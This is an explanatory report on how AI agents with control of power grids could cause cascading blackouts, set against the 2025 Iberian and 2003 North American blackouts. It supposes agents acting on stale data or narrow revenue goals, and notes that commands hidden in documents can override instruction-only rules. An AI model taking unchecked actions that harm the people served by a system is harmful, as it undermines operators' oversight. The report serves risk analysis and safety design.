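# Cascading infrastructure damage from AI agents with operational control

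## Cascades, coupling and operational control: the basic ideas

Power grids, data networks, supply chains and industrial plants depend on continual control decisions, such as which line carries the current, which server takes the traffic and which valve opens. People make some of these decisions, and automatic devices make many more. AI agents could now make them too. An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions with tools over many steps. It has operational control if it can change the state of running equipment or services, but not if it only reads data or gives advice.

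The threat begins when an operator gives an agent a legitimate goal, such as lower costs or fewer overloaded lines, and access to real controls. The agent takes steps that look sensible on the measurements it has. No single step is reckless, but together they push the system past the point where failures in some parts start causing others to fail, and a region loses power or communications.

An AI agent with operational control can cause cascading infrastructure damage without anyone intending it. The agent holds access that its owner granted, works on the task that its owner set, and might well stop if told to. This differs from an attack, in which somebody picks a target and means to damage it, and from AI takeover scenarios, in which a system gathers power against the will of the people who run it. Much of the defence against an attack consists of keeping the attacker out, but passwords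 and firewalls do little against an agent that is already inside with permission.

The largest blackouts and IT failures on record involved no AI agents, though agents have been involved in two outages of computer services. The older cases are still the best available evidence because investigators documented them closely and they show how automatic actions can spread damage even when each device works as designed.

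### A cascade in three lines

Suppose three identical power lines run side by side from a group of power stations to a city. Each line has a rating of 100 megawatts (MW) and carries 70, so the city draws 210 MW through them. One line fails. The city still draws 210 MW, so the two remaining lines carry 105 MW each, 5% above their rating. A protective relay, a device that automatically disconnects equipment when a measurement passes a set limit, disconnects one of the two to prevent damage. The last line must then carry 210 MW, more than twice its rating, so its relay disconnects it as well, and the city loses power even though only the first line had a fault.

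This is a cascade, a failure that spreads because each failed part overloads or disconnects others, or sends them misleading information. The relays worked correctly. Each protected its own line, and none had any information about the city.

How far and how fast such a failure spreads depends on coupling, which is how strongly and how quickly a change in one part forces a change in another. The three lines are tightly coupled. When one fails, each of the other two picks up 35 MW, half of what the failed line carried, almost at once and without anyone deciding that it should. A supply chain can be just as strongly coupled but much slower, since a factory with two weeks of parts in its warehouse has two weeks to find another supplier.

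Grid engineers guard against the first step of a cascade with the N-1 rule, the requirement that a grid survive the loss of any single major component. They build this protection in beforehand because a single fault can do its damage before an operator has time to react. For the three lines the arithmetic is short. After one failure two lines remain, and together they can carry 200 MW, so the city must never draw more than 200 MW through all three. That is about 67 MW per line. With *n* identical lines the permitted loading is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the rating: 50% for two lines, 67% for three, 90% for ten. (How close to such limits a whole network can run before collapse becomes likely is a harder problem, which the Italian blackout of 2003 illustrates.)

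At 70 MW per line, the corridor was already 10 MW over its safe limit before anything failed, yet each line on its own seemed to have 30 MW to spare. An agent that checks lines one at a time, or that its owner rewards for using idle capacity, will mistake this reserve for spare capacity.

After the first failure, operators can still keep the rest of the grid running by deliberately cutting off some customers, which is called load shedding. If they drop 10 MW of demand while both remaining lines are in service, each line falls back to 100 MW and the other 200 MW of customers keep their power. Once the second line has gone, they must drop 110 MW, more than half the city, to save the last one. They also have less time to act. A slightly overloaded line heats up slowly, and depending on the relay's settings the operators may have minutes; at twice the rating they may have seconds or less. The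 intervention window is the time between the first detectable sign of trouble and the point after which collapse can no longer be prevented. Much of the case for or against human oversight of an agent depends on how long this window is.

Suppose two agents run the corridor, starting from a safe 60 MW on each of the three lines. The first, which plans maintenance, calculates that two lines can carry the 180 MW at 90 MW each, within their rating, and switches off the third for inspection. The second, which buys power, has not seen this change, and its latest data show three lines at 60 MW. It brings in another 30 MW from the distant stations to replace an expensive plant in the city, expecting 70 MW per line. Both agents calculated correctly from their data, but the two remaining lines now carry 105 MW each, and the cascade follows as before without a fault anywhere.

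The N-1 rule would have forbidden both moves if something had enforced it when they were made. Two lines carrying a total of 180 MW cannot survive the loss of one, and neither can three lines carrying 210 MW. But control centres check their grids against the rule with software that runs periodically, and each run can take minutes. An agent that acts several times between runs is relying on results for a grid that has since changed.

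*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as running in a loop in which it observes the state of its environment, reasons about what to do, acts and updates its memory. Errors can accumulate from one round to the next, and some actions cannot be reversed. With several agents, a small error can also spread through the group, because one agent's action becomes part of what the next agent observes. The survey includes power systems among its tightly coupled cases. It also contrasts agents with older automation. A relay applies a fixed rule that an engineer can test in advance, whereas an agent can compose a sequence of actions that nobody has tried before.

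### Four levels of access

How much of this can happen depends on what the agent's owner allows it to do. Four levels are enough for most purposes.

| Level | What the agent does in the three-line corridor | What stands between the agent and the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Reports that each line carries 70 MW and that the corridor breaks the N-1 rule | It has no channel for commands |
| Advise | Recommends that the operator bring 10 MW of local generation online | A person decides and gives the command |
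| Act after approval | Prepares the command and sends it once the operator confirms | A person's confirmation |
| Act alone | Sends the command | Only the limits in the surrounding software and hardware |

The middle levels are less secure than they look. An agent that only gives advice can still cause harm if someone acts on it. *AI for the Grid*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that an opaque system's output is difficult to check before operators use it to make system-wide changes. The value of approval depends on how much time and information the approver has. An operator who must confirm a command within twenty seconds, based on a summary the agent wrote, probably adds little more than a delay.

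The word "agent" does not reliably indicate how much operational control a system has. Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, a German trade article of September 2026, notes that two German agencies have used it differently. The German Energy Agency has applied it to sets of specialised programs that exchange information under fixed rules, while the federal cybersecurity office uses it for software based on a language model that can act without a person confirming each step. The article argues that the important difference is in a system's access rights, above all whether it may write data or only read it.

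Haufe compares two cases. In a network planning pilot at a German distribution network operator, one software component requests missing documents without being told to, and another copies details from scanned plans into the planning data. Staff check the results. The Fraunhofer institute IOSB-AST has built an agent for the grid control room that only reads data. The planning system therefore changes records while the control-room agent changes nothing, although most people would probably consider the control room the more dangerous setting. Haufe concludes that a company should judge each working step by what it can change and how often it runs, whether anyone can undo it before harm occurs, and whether people can check the situation beforehand and the result afterwards.

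The second test is the hard one to meet in tightly coupled systems. Switching off a line is easy to undo under normal conditions, but in the corridor above it can't be undone once the next relay acts. Whether the relay acts depends on what the other agent has done in the meantime.

Writing to a database can also affect equipment indirectly. CAISO, California's grid operator, explains in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that its staff check requests to take power lines or generators out of service for maintenance because wrong or incomplete data in a request can cause problems in real-time operation. An agent with write access to such requests would not control any breakers, but it could still affect which lines control room operators believe are available.

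Access also has a width. Blast radius means everything that one action or one set of credentials can affect. An agent that adjusts one transformer, with credentials for that transformer only, has a small one. Give the same agent a login for the whole control system and its blast radius is the whole network, even if its task never changes. Written instructions do not shrink it. A language model cannot reliably tell the content of a document from a command hidden inside it, as Haufe reports from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, so a rule that exists only in the agent's instructions can fail. The rule takes effect when the surrounding software enforces it, for example through narrow write permissions. (A hidden command of this kind is an attack, but an honest misreading by the agent would meet the same missing barrier.)

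### Where AI stood in grid operations in late 2026

Most of the documented use of agents in the power sector was in planning. T&D World reports on a program from Amazon Web Services (AWS), developed with the American utility Duke Energy, in which agents carry out parts of interconnection studies. These studies show whether the grid can take a new power station or a large new customer. A large backlog adds to the pressure for such programs. At the end of 2025, more than 2,000 gigawatts of generation and storage were waiting for a transmission connection in the United States. The agents prepare data and set up the simulations, conventional software calculates the physics, and Duke Energy's engineers make all final engineering decisions. AWS, the vendor, says that data preparation fell from about two weeks to hours for one customer.

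AI spread more slowly in control rooms. CSIS cites International Energy Agency surveys in which 70% of grid operators reported using some form of AI in asset management and planning, and 23% reported using it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. The operators doubted that they should rely on AI for critical decisions and preferred software that advises them.

The German agent, GridCompanion, fits that preference. Fraunhofer IOSB-AST's *KI-Assistenz für die Netzleitwarte* (2026) describes a read-only connection to the operator's existing systems. The agent chooses and runs conventional analysis tools, for instance to help resolve a disturbance, and the human operator stays responsible throughout. An earlier announcement, Fraunhofer IOSB-AST's *GridCompanion* (2025), also announced automated recommendations for action, which puts the system at the level of advice. In April 2026 the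 product was still on trial with three pilot customers. One of them, Munich's municipal utility, was using it on a local test platform, with power-flow calculation as the first application.

California's pilot was similar. CAISO described a prototype AI "co-pilot" to look for anomalies in maintenance requests. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, its agents can plan and execute multi-step tasks and make recommendations to operators in real time. The supplier's product page, OATI's *AI Genie*, lists an "Autonomy Agent" among the components, under a heading that includes the phrase "operator-in-the-loop autonomy". A buyer would have to check the permissions to find out what that means in practice.

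The US Department of Energy was paying for research in the same direction. Its Argonne National Laboratory built a system in which language models coordinate specialised agents, including one that schedules generation and another that simulates hurricanes and the outages that might follow. *GridMind* reports that the system consistently gave correct results on standard grid models with several language models, including GPT-5. The tests did not involve a live grid, and the laboratory presents the system as a co-pilot that does not replace operators. On 22 July 2026, the department announced nearly 300 initial projects under its Genesis Mission, a national programme for AI in science. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory leads one on improving decisions in power system planning and operation (PNNL, 2026). Awards in this first phase fund research workflows and their evaluation, so any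 use in control rooms is further off.

Schäfer and Kummerow, at the Fraunhofer organisation that developed GridCompanion, tested an agent that acts on a simulated grid, relieving overloaded lines by reconfiguring the network or changing transformer settings. In first experiments, it did so consistently across several scenarios. The technical step from advice to action is therefore short, and GridCompanion stayed at the advisory level because of a choice about access.

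As of early October 2026, public accounts from American and German grid operators, laboratories and suppliers contain no confirmed case of a language-model agent with unsupervised control of grid equipment. This finding does not cover China, or telecoms, logistics and process plants, and a company that ran such a trial might not publish it. The US Department of Energy's 2024 forecast that autonomous active control by AI was unlikely in the near term is now only of historical interest, because it was about a much earlier generation of systems.

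Protective relays on a power grid already disconnect lines without human approval, as they did in the three-line corridor. An agent with write access would work among thousands of relays and automatic controllers, each following its own local rule and most acting faster than any language model.

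## The Iberian blackout of April 2025: local rules that brought down two national grids

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power grids of continental Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity, and some parts of Spain had no power for up to 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, set up an expert panel under EU law to find out why. The panel's 49 members came from grid operators and regulators across Europe, and two experts from unaffected countries led it. The panel published its final report in March 2026.

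ENTSO-E's media briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first there to cascade through overvoltage. Power stations disconnected while the voltage around them was too high. The three-line corridor is a poor model of this blackout because the cascade didn't require an overloaded line.

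No AI agent was involved. The panel's root cause tree names generators, protection settings, manually operated equipment and rules for voltage control. The case is useful because simple automatic devices did most of the damage, and an engineer could have defended most of the rules they followed.

### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a line. Spain's main transmission grid has a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV), and the actual voltage varies by a few percent. Too high a voltage damages insulation and electronics, so plant owners install protective relays that respond to overvoltage.

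The voltage in an area depends heavily on reactive power. In an alternating-current grid, voltage and current swing back and forth 50 times a second. Transformers, motors and the lines themselves store a little energy in electric or magnetic fields during one part of each swing and return it during another. This energy does no useful work, but its movement uses line capacity and shifts the voltage. Engineers call the flow reactive power and measure it in megavars (Mvar), to distinguish it from the active power that customers use, which they measure in megawatts. By convention, coils absorb reactive power and capacitors produce it. A surplus raises the local voltage and a shortage lowers it. Reactive power travels poorly over long distances, so a surplus has to be absorbed in or near the region where it occurs.

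A high-voltage line acts as a capacitor and a coil at once. In Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, the two effects appear as separate terms, which for a whole line come to roughly

*Q* = *X I*² − *B V*²

where *Q* is the reactive power that the line absorbs, *I* the current, *V* the voltage, and *X* and *B* are constants of the line. On a heavily loaded line the first term is larger and the line absorbs reactive power. On a lightly loaded one the second term wins, and the line becomes a source that raises the voltage. Taking load off lines would have saved the three-line corridor. In Spain that spring it made matters worse.

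Grid operators can absorb surplus reactive power in several ways. They can connect shunt reactors, which are large coils that are either on or off. Generators can absorb a variable amount if their controls allow it. So can STATCOMs, which are power-electronic devices that adjust their absorption within a fraction of a second.

### From the oscillations to the collapse

The voltage in Spain had fluctuated noticeably since about 10:30 that morning. In the half hour before the collapse, two oscillations passed through the grid. An oscillation is a rhythmic swing of power and frequency between parts of a network, and it can break up the network if it grows. The first lasted from 12:03 to 12:08 and came from a power converter in southern Spain. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22, was a slower swing across the whole continental grid.

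The Spanish and French operators followed a common protocol for damping the oscillations. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) lists three measures from the panel's earlier factual report: the operators switched on additional lines, reduced the flow from Spain to France, and set the direct-current link between the two countries to transmit a fixed amount of power. The oscillations died down. But each additional line produced reactive power, and the existing lines absorbed less of it because lower exports reduced the current they carried. The voltage rose but stayed within the permitted range. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and they had not reconnected all of them when the voltage began its final rise.

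| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW; voltage climbs |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW disconnect near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are all open |
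| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stops exporting to France |

Why a drop in output should raise the voltage takes some explaining. Spanish rules required renewable plants to run at a fixed power factor, which means that their reactive power stays in constant proportion to their active power. If *P* is the active power and *pf* the power factor, a plant absorbs

*Q* = *P* × tan(arccos *pf*)

Albustami and Taha use an illustrative power factor of 0.98, which gives a multiplier of about 0.203. A group of plants producing 1,000 MW then absorbs 203 Mvar. If the group's output drops by 500 MW, its absorption falls by about 100 Mvar. The voltage was already rising, so the grid got less absorption when it needed more. A plant in voltage control mode would have measured the rise and absorbed more, within its limits, even as its output fell.

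Other changes in the same minute had the same effect. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, 208 MW of smaller wind and solar units ramped down or disconnected for reasons still unknown, and the net load of the distribution grids rose by about 317 MW. Some of that rise came from rooftop solar systems that switched off automatically because of the high voltage.

The Granada disconnection did more harm than one would expect from the loss of 355 MW. Albustami and Taha, citing the final report, put the absorption there just before the trip at 165 Mvar, or 0.46 Mvar per megawatt, more than twice the ratio in the example above. The loss of one transformer therefore instantly removed more absorption than the whole 500 MW reduction would have at a power factor of 0.98.

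The voltage on the 400 kV side of that transformer was 417.9 kV, below even Portugal's stricter limit of 420 kV. A trip can still happen at that voltage because many plants have their relays on the lower-voltage side of a transformer, where the voltage can be too high while the transmission side looks normal. Control room operators who monitor only the transmission voltage get no warning of such a trip.

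Nineteen seconds later the plants near Badajoz disconnected, and within another two seconds so did plants in Segovia, Huelva, Sevilla and Cáceres, and more in Badajoz. Including the losses in the distribution grids, Spain was by then short by about 2.5 gigawatts, while Portugal had lost no plants.

### How each disconnection caused the next

A made-up example shows why the last step was so abrupt. Four plants each absorb 100 Mvar, and each has a relay that disconnects it at 435 kV. Losing one plant raises the voltage at the others by 4 kV. If the voltage starts at 430 kV and one plant fails for an unrelated reason, the voltage at the other three rises to 434 kV and they stay connected. If it starts 2 kV higher, the same failure raises it to 436 kV and all four plants are lost.

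A relay's margin is the gap between the present voltage and its trip setting. Each disconnection raises the voltage and shrinks the remaining margins, and the cascade continues as long as the latest rise exceeds the margin at some other relay. In the three-line corridor, the failed line's current moved onto its neighbours, whereas here the neighbours lost a service that the failed plant had been providing. Their owners may not have known they depended on it.

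Spanish rules left little margin between the highest permitted grid voltage and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. The harmonised European range for this voltage level ends at 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV in transient conditions. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service, so the guaranteed margin was 0 or 5 kV. With the European limit, it would have been 15 or 20 kV.

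A second feedback loop was slower. When rooftop solar disconnects, the houses below it draw more power from the transmission grid, and higher voltage also makes many appliances consume more. According to ENTSO-E's briefing, these changes in flow reduced the load on some transmission lines, which raised the voltage again.

According to the panel, much of this was due to bad configuration. Some overvoltage relays were set below the limits that the rules required, and some acted instantly, with no delay to let a brief spike pass. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) counts at least 10 noncompliant disconnections. Enforcing the rules might not have been enough, because with a guaranteed margin of 5 kV or less, fully compliant plants could also have disconnected one another, only a little later.

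The panel could not establish the cause of most of the early trips, as T&D World also reports, and it had trouble getting good data from several Spanish distribution companies and generators. The measurements of voltage and lost generation support the explanation of a feedback loop across the system as a whole, but they do not show that every plant disconnected because of its own overvoltage relay.

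### Why the safeguards did not stop it

Automatic load shedding worked as designed in both countries, but it was designed for a shortage of generation rather than for overvoltage. Such a shortage makes the grid's frequency fall, and load shedding starts only once the frequency drops below a set level. On 28 April, the frequency fell only after overvoltage had disconnected the generators, so load shedding started too late to prevent those disconnections.

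Load shedding may even have added to the problem. Cutting off customers takes load off the lines, and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, warns in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) that load shedding can worsen overvoltage in systems with poor voltage control. It can also disconnect solar panels on the same circuits as the customers, which defeats part of its purpose.

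The direct-current link is a smaller example of a setting that was sound when operators chose it but stayed in place after conditions changed. They had fixed the link's power to help with the oscillations. When Iberia ran short of generation, the link kept exporting to France at the set value, and it was the last connection to disconnect.

Spain's many shunt reactors could have absorbed much of the surplus reactive power, but at 12:32 about 58% of their capacity was in service. The rest stayed idle because operators had to decide which reactor to connect and then switch it in, and they ran out of time. The panel concluded that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. On that timescale, only equipment that adjusts its reactive power continuously, such as suitably controlled generators, STATCOMs and direct-current converters, could have held the voltage down.

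Conventional power stations were meant to provide some of this voltage control. The panel found that several large ones met their reference value for reactive power less than 75% of the time. The rules did not specify how quickly plants had to react to a change in voltage, and a plant that fell short paid no penalty.

The panel also ran simulations, which showed that larger reactive power margins, meaning more unused capacity to absorb reactive power, could have prevented the cascade, but more inertia would not have. Inertia is the tendency of heavy spinning turbines to keep turning, which slows any change in frequency. Solar panels have none, and after the blackout some commentators blamed Spain's reliance on renewables. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, a commentary from the UK Energy Research Centre, quotes the panel's finding that Iberia would have lost synchronism even with much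 higher inertia. When the generators disconnected, the peninsula lost the electrical pull that kept it in step with the rest of Europe, too quickly for spinning mass to make up for it.

The renewable plants' fixed power factor was still one of the causes of the blackout. But it was an operating rule, and the same plants could have helped protect the grid under a different control mode.

The companies involved disagree about who should have acted. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, argued that its reactors had worked correctly and that certain generators had not absorbed the reactive power required of them. It said that reactors are static devices and cannot replace the dynamic control that generators must provide. EPRI's review is more critical of the grid operator, but Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations, paid for it, so neither account comes from a neutral party.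 The panel assigned no liability. It found that generators underperformed and that usable reactors stood idle, which gives some support to both sides.

EPRI's criticism is most interesting where it concerns the hours before the collapse. Operators carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. Tools for N-1 checks typically run only every 5, 10 or 15 minutes, so the operators, like the two agents in the corridor, may have been working from outdated results. (EPRI notes that no public document describes which of these tools the Spanish control room had or what they showed.)

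At around 10:30, high voltage had already caused some customers' equipment to disconnect. EPRI argues that operators elsewhere would have responded to such signs by starting hydroelectric units that react quickly to voltage changes, even at extra cost. In recordings that Endesa supplied, transmission operators said that the south was short of such generation and that the market's order of dispatch was an obstacle to getting more. If EPRI is right, people had about two hours to make the system safer. Once the Granada transformer tripped, synchronism was lost in 22 seconds, and people had no practical way to intervene in that time.

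### Sound rules with nobody checking the sum

Each controller followed a local rule. An overvoltage relay measured a single voltage to protect equipment. A solar plant's controller followed an output target and a fixed ratio. The load-shedding relays responded only to frequency. The operators who dealt with the oscillations followed a protocol that worked for oscillations. In most cases the owner could have justified the rule to an inspector, and testing each device on its own would have found only settings that were wrong.

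Red Eléctrica was responsible for the whole system, and its staff were the closest thing to an overall controller. But they acted by hand, with little data on the relays inside private plants and almost none on rooftop solar. The devices fast enough to matter in the final minute received no information about the rest of the grid.

An N-1 check would not necessarily have closed this gap. Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha (2026) point out in *The Race between Protection and Control* that the usual software for this check examines flows and voltages after they have settled. It does not include the plants' relay settings or compare the relays' speed with that of the controls that might prevent a trip. A grid can therefore pass the check even if a single disconnection would start a cascade.

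AI agents could enter such a system without anyone giving them control of the grid. Suppose a company lets an agent set the output of its solar plants to earn the most money. When the market price turns negative, the agent cuts production at once, as the company intends. According to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026), the final report mentions rapid cuts like this after negative prices as a source of stress on the grid. At a fixed power factor, each cut also reduces the reactive power the plants absorb. If several companies use similar agents that react to the same price, they will cut production at the same time.

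The agent in this example has credentials only for its owner's plants, so the damage it could do looks small on an access list. The Granada relay had even less reach, since it could open only one transformer. In a tightly coupled grid near its limits, access rights are a poor guide to how far the effects of an action will spread. To judge that, a company that grants an agent access would need to know the state of the grid around its plants, and in Spain even the grid operator lacked much of that information.

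A capable agent might do better than the fixed rules. It could account for the local voltage before cutting output, or spread the cut over several minutes. But someone would have to make that part of its task and give it the measurements. A company that pays only for revenue has no obvious reason to do either, just as the Spanish power stations had no financial reason to meet their reactive power targets.

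### Faster automation as part of the remedy

Although the blackout involved a cascade of automatic actions, the panel's recommendations move towards automating a decision that people now make. Power Magazine lists automatic control of shunt reactors among the recommendations. Enlit describes the wording more cautiously, as advice that operators analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach where appropriate, but the direction is the same.

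Other countries already do this. EPRI reports that France's grid operator has automatic switching on roughly half of its static reactive-power equipment. In Sweden in 2022, a seven-second fault caused 35 such devices to switch automatically in quick succession. The voltage briefly went too low and too high, but no customers lost supply. EPRI adds that engineers must size and place the devices carefully, since a badly designed scheme can itself leave the voltage too high or too low.

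An automatic reactor connects when the voltage is high and lowers it. An overvoltage relay responds to the same measurement by disconnecting its plant, and if the plant was absorbing reactive power, this raises the voltage for everyone else. Both devices are fast and automatic, so a general preference for or against automation would have been of little help to Spain.

Most of the panel's other recommendations follow the same logic. Generators should switch from a fixed power factor to voltage control wherever possible, to counteract rises in voltage. Plants should smooth out rapid changes in output. Spain should keep to the 420 kV limit, and grid operators should check the protection settings of generators, keep enough reactive power in reserve and be able to see that reserve in real time. Emergency schemes should also respond to fast voltage changes. The recommendations are voluntary, and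 Red Eléctrica said that Spain had already carried out many of them or was doing so.

Albustami and colleagues simulated four deliberately stressed grids to study how fast the automation has to be. One of the grids reproduces the mechanism of the Iberian cascade. They assumed that a STATCOM starts to act after 20 milliseconds, a change in a plant's own reactive power setting after 100 milliseconds, and a manually switched reactor after 30 seconds. A relay in their model trips only if the voltage stays too high for a set delay, so a control that brings the voltage down in time prevents the trip.

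In one run on a standard test grid, a large customer disconnects and the voltage at one plant jumps above its limit. With a relay delay of 0.16 seconds and no countermeasure, that plant trips and nine others follow. If the plants together absorb an extra 48 Mvar, the voltage falls enough after 0.13 seconds to reset the relay, 28 milliseconds before it would have tripped the plant, and all the plants stay connected. Across 108 dangerous events in the four grids, tested with relay delays of 0.16 seconds and 1 second, plants tripped 1,363 times without fast control and never with it.

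These figures cover only the first two seconds after each event, and they depend on relays resetting as soon as the voltage falls below the trip setting. Many real relays reset only after it falls further. A 2% difference in the reset level could change the amount of reactive power needed as much as the relay delay did. The simulations also assume that the plants follow the new settings on time, which the Spanish power stations had not always done.

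A relay that acted within 20 milliseconds could disconnect its plant before even the fastest control had any effect. People can protect such a plant only beforehand, for example by lengthening the relay's delay, lowering the voltage or avoiding a risky switching action. They can take these steps in the hours and months before an emergency, when human judgement is still fast enough.

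## The North American blackout of August 2003: how long human operators have

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off power to an estimated 50 million people in eight American states and the Canadian province of Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost there range from $4 billion to $10 billion. People in Ohio had an hour to respond, compared with 22 seconds in Spain after the Granada transformer tripped, but for most of that hour the operators in charge did not know that anything was wrong.

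The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start of the blackout to FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. The company did not understand its network's weaknesses, failed to notice the network deteriorating, and let trees grow too close to its lines. The regional organisations that should have helped it lacked up-to-date information. Conventional monitoring software also failed, but no AI agent was involved.

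### An alarm system that stopped silently

Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled while processing an event. New data piled up behind that event until they overflowed the program's storage. From then on, no alarm sounded or appeared on a screen. The control system could not report that the alarms had stopped, so to the operators the failure looked the same as a period with nothing to report.

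At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm program failed. Its work, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. The computers paged the company's IT staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08 and checked that its programs were running. The alarms were still not working, but the IT staff did not ask the control room whether they were.

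| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | Alarm program stalls |
| 14:27 | Star–South Canton line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects |
| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring utility, calls about this; FirstEnergy has no alarm for it |
| 15:05:41 | Harding–Chamberlin line hits a tree and disconnects |
| 15:19 | AEP calls again, with confirmation from its substation |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna–Juniper line hits a tree and disconnects |
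| 15:41:35 | Star–South Canton disconnects for good |
| 15:42 | An operator tells IT staff that the event display has stopped updating |
| 15:45 | The shift supervisor tells his manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star line disconnects because of overload |
| 16:10:45 | The Northeast separates from the rest of the eastern grid |
| 16:13 | The collapse is complete, with more than 508 generating units lost |

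The three lines that hit trees were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, so none was overloaded by that measure. But lines sag as they warm up, and each loss pushed more current onto the others. The smaller 138 kV lines also took on load and began to fail at 15:39.

At 15:05 the grid still met the N-1 rule. Investigators tested more than 800 possible failures, including the loss of Harding–Chamberlin, and found that the grid could have survived any one of them. After that line failed, the grid no longer met the rule. The industry gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to meet it again, but Hanna–Juniper disconnected after 26. A company could therefore have kept within the time limit and still lost the second line. The limit gives good protection if failures are rare and independent, but these shared a cause because FirstEnergy had neglected the trees under all three lines.

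### Warnings by telephone

Most of FirstEnergy's control system kept working. It collected correct measurements and sent them to neighbouring organisations, some of which called to ask what was happening. AEP called about Star–South Canton three times. The operator of the Perry nuclear plant called three times between 15:35 and 15:46 to report voltage spikes, and warned in the last call that the plant was close to disconnecting.

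FirstEnergy's operators checked these reports against their own screens, saw no alarms and concluded that the fault was elsewhere. One of them called it "somebody else's problem". A tree-trimming crew that saw the contact on Hanna–Juniper reported it at 15:45 but named the wrong line, and the operator could see that current was still flowing on the line they named. Different operators took the calls and kept separate handwritten logs, and one of them worked across the hall, so nobody put the reports together.

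The regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), might have noticed the pattern, but its program for estimating the state of the grid had stopped giving usable results because its model omitted an outage on another company's line. MISO received signals that breakers had opened on the Harding–Chamberlin line, but staff had to look up which line each breaker belonged to. They discovered that the line was out when they reviewed the log that evening.

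NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the industry's reliability organisation, holds the operators partly responsible. They received no new alarms after 14:14 and, by NERC's count, took more than 90 minutes to suspect the alarm program. The criticism seems fair, but a missing signal is harder to notice than an unusual one, and nobody had given the operators a tool that would have shown them the alarms had stopped.

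A control room that replaces its alarm lists with summaries written by an AI agent could have the same problem. If the agent stalls, or loses part of its data without reporting the gap, the last reassuring summary stays on the screen. An agent could also help, for example by comparing calls from several neighbouring grid operators with the measurements. But someone has to check regularly, without relying on the agent, that it is still working.

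### How much load, and by when

The investigators used a computer model of the grid to test whether load shedding could have stopped the blackout. They simulated cutting 500 MW of load, and then a further 500 MW, in the Cleveland and Akron area before 15:41. Cutting this load might not have saved the Star–South Canton line, which had already touched a tree, but in the model it kept the Sammis–Star line in service.

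By the time the Sammis–Star line was about to fail, the required load cut had risen to 1,500 MW. Cutting that much would have reduced the line's load from 120% of its rating to 101% and raised the voltage at its Star end from 90.8% of nominal to 95.9%. The Task Force concluded that dropping 1,500 MW in the area before 16:05:57, by hand or automatically, could have averted the blackout. The blackout took down 61,800 MW, about 41 times as much. In the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, Silverstein said that with this cut the blackout "would have been a local Ohio problem".

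The finding concerns only the grid, however. Even if FirstEnergy's staff had made the correct decision at 15:45, they might not have made the cut in time. The company had no automatic load shedding for low voltage. It could disconnect few customers remotely and had to send people out to operate switches for the rest. Its emergency plan was designed for energy shortages, which leave time to rotate the cuts between districts.

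### Response time against the intervention window

Human response time has four parts:

*T* = *t*(detect) + *t*(diagnose) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act)

Detecting means noticing that something has changed. Diagnosing means working out what is wrong and where. Deciding means choosing a remedy and getting any necessary permission, and acting lasts until the remedy takes effect on the equipment. People can prevent the collapse only if *T* is smaller than the intervention window, *W*.

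In Ohio, operators had just over 60 minutes between the loss of Harding–Chamberlin and the loss of Sammis–Star. Suppose a crew with working alarms needs 1 minute to detect the first loss, 10 to diagnose it, 5 to decide on load shedding and 10 to carry it out. The first three figures are guesses. The last matches the ten-minute limit for manual load shedding in a standard that the Northeast adopted after a blackout in 1965. The crew would need 26 minutes in total, which leaves about 34 to spare.

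FirstEnergy's operators became aware of the line losses at about 15:45, about 40 minutes after the first one. With the other figures unchanged, they would have needed 65 minutes, five more than they had. The silent alarm failure alone would have made their response too late instead of finishing with time to spare, even if they had done everything else equally well. The diagnosis was also slow. At 15:56, nine minutes before Sammis–Star disconnected, an operator still believed that AEP had lost major equipment.

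The time operators need also depends on the remedy they choose. Grid operators usually relieve an overloaded line by cutting back scheduled power sales across it, which takes 30 to 60 minutes to work. In Ohio, that alone would have taken most or all of the available time, not counting the time needed to detect and diagnose the problem.

Unusual remedies take longer to approve. At 15:35, AEP asked PJM, the grid operator that coordinated reliability for it, to arrange 350 MW of this relief for Star–South Canton. Most such requests are for 25 to 50 MW, so staff tried to find out why this one was so large. The line disconnected about six minutes later, while they were still discussing it. Their caution was reasonable, and the investigators later found that the relief would have done little good. An operator who receives an unusually drastic recommendation from an AI agent faces the same problem,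 because checking it may use up the time left to act.

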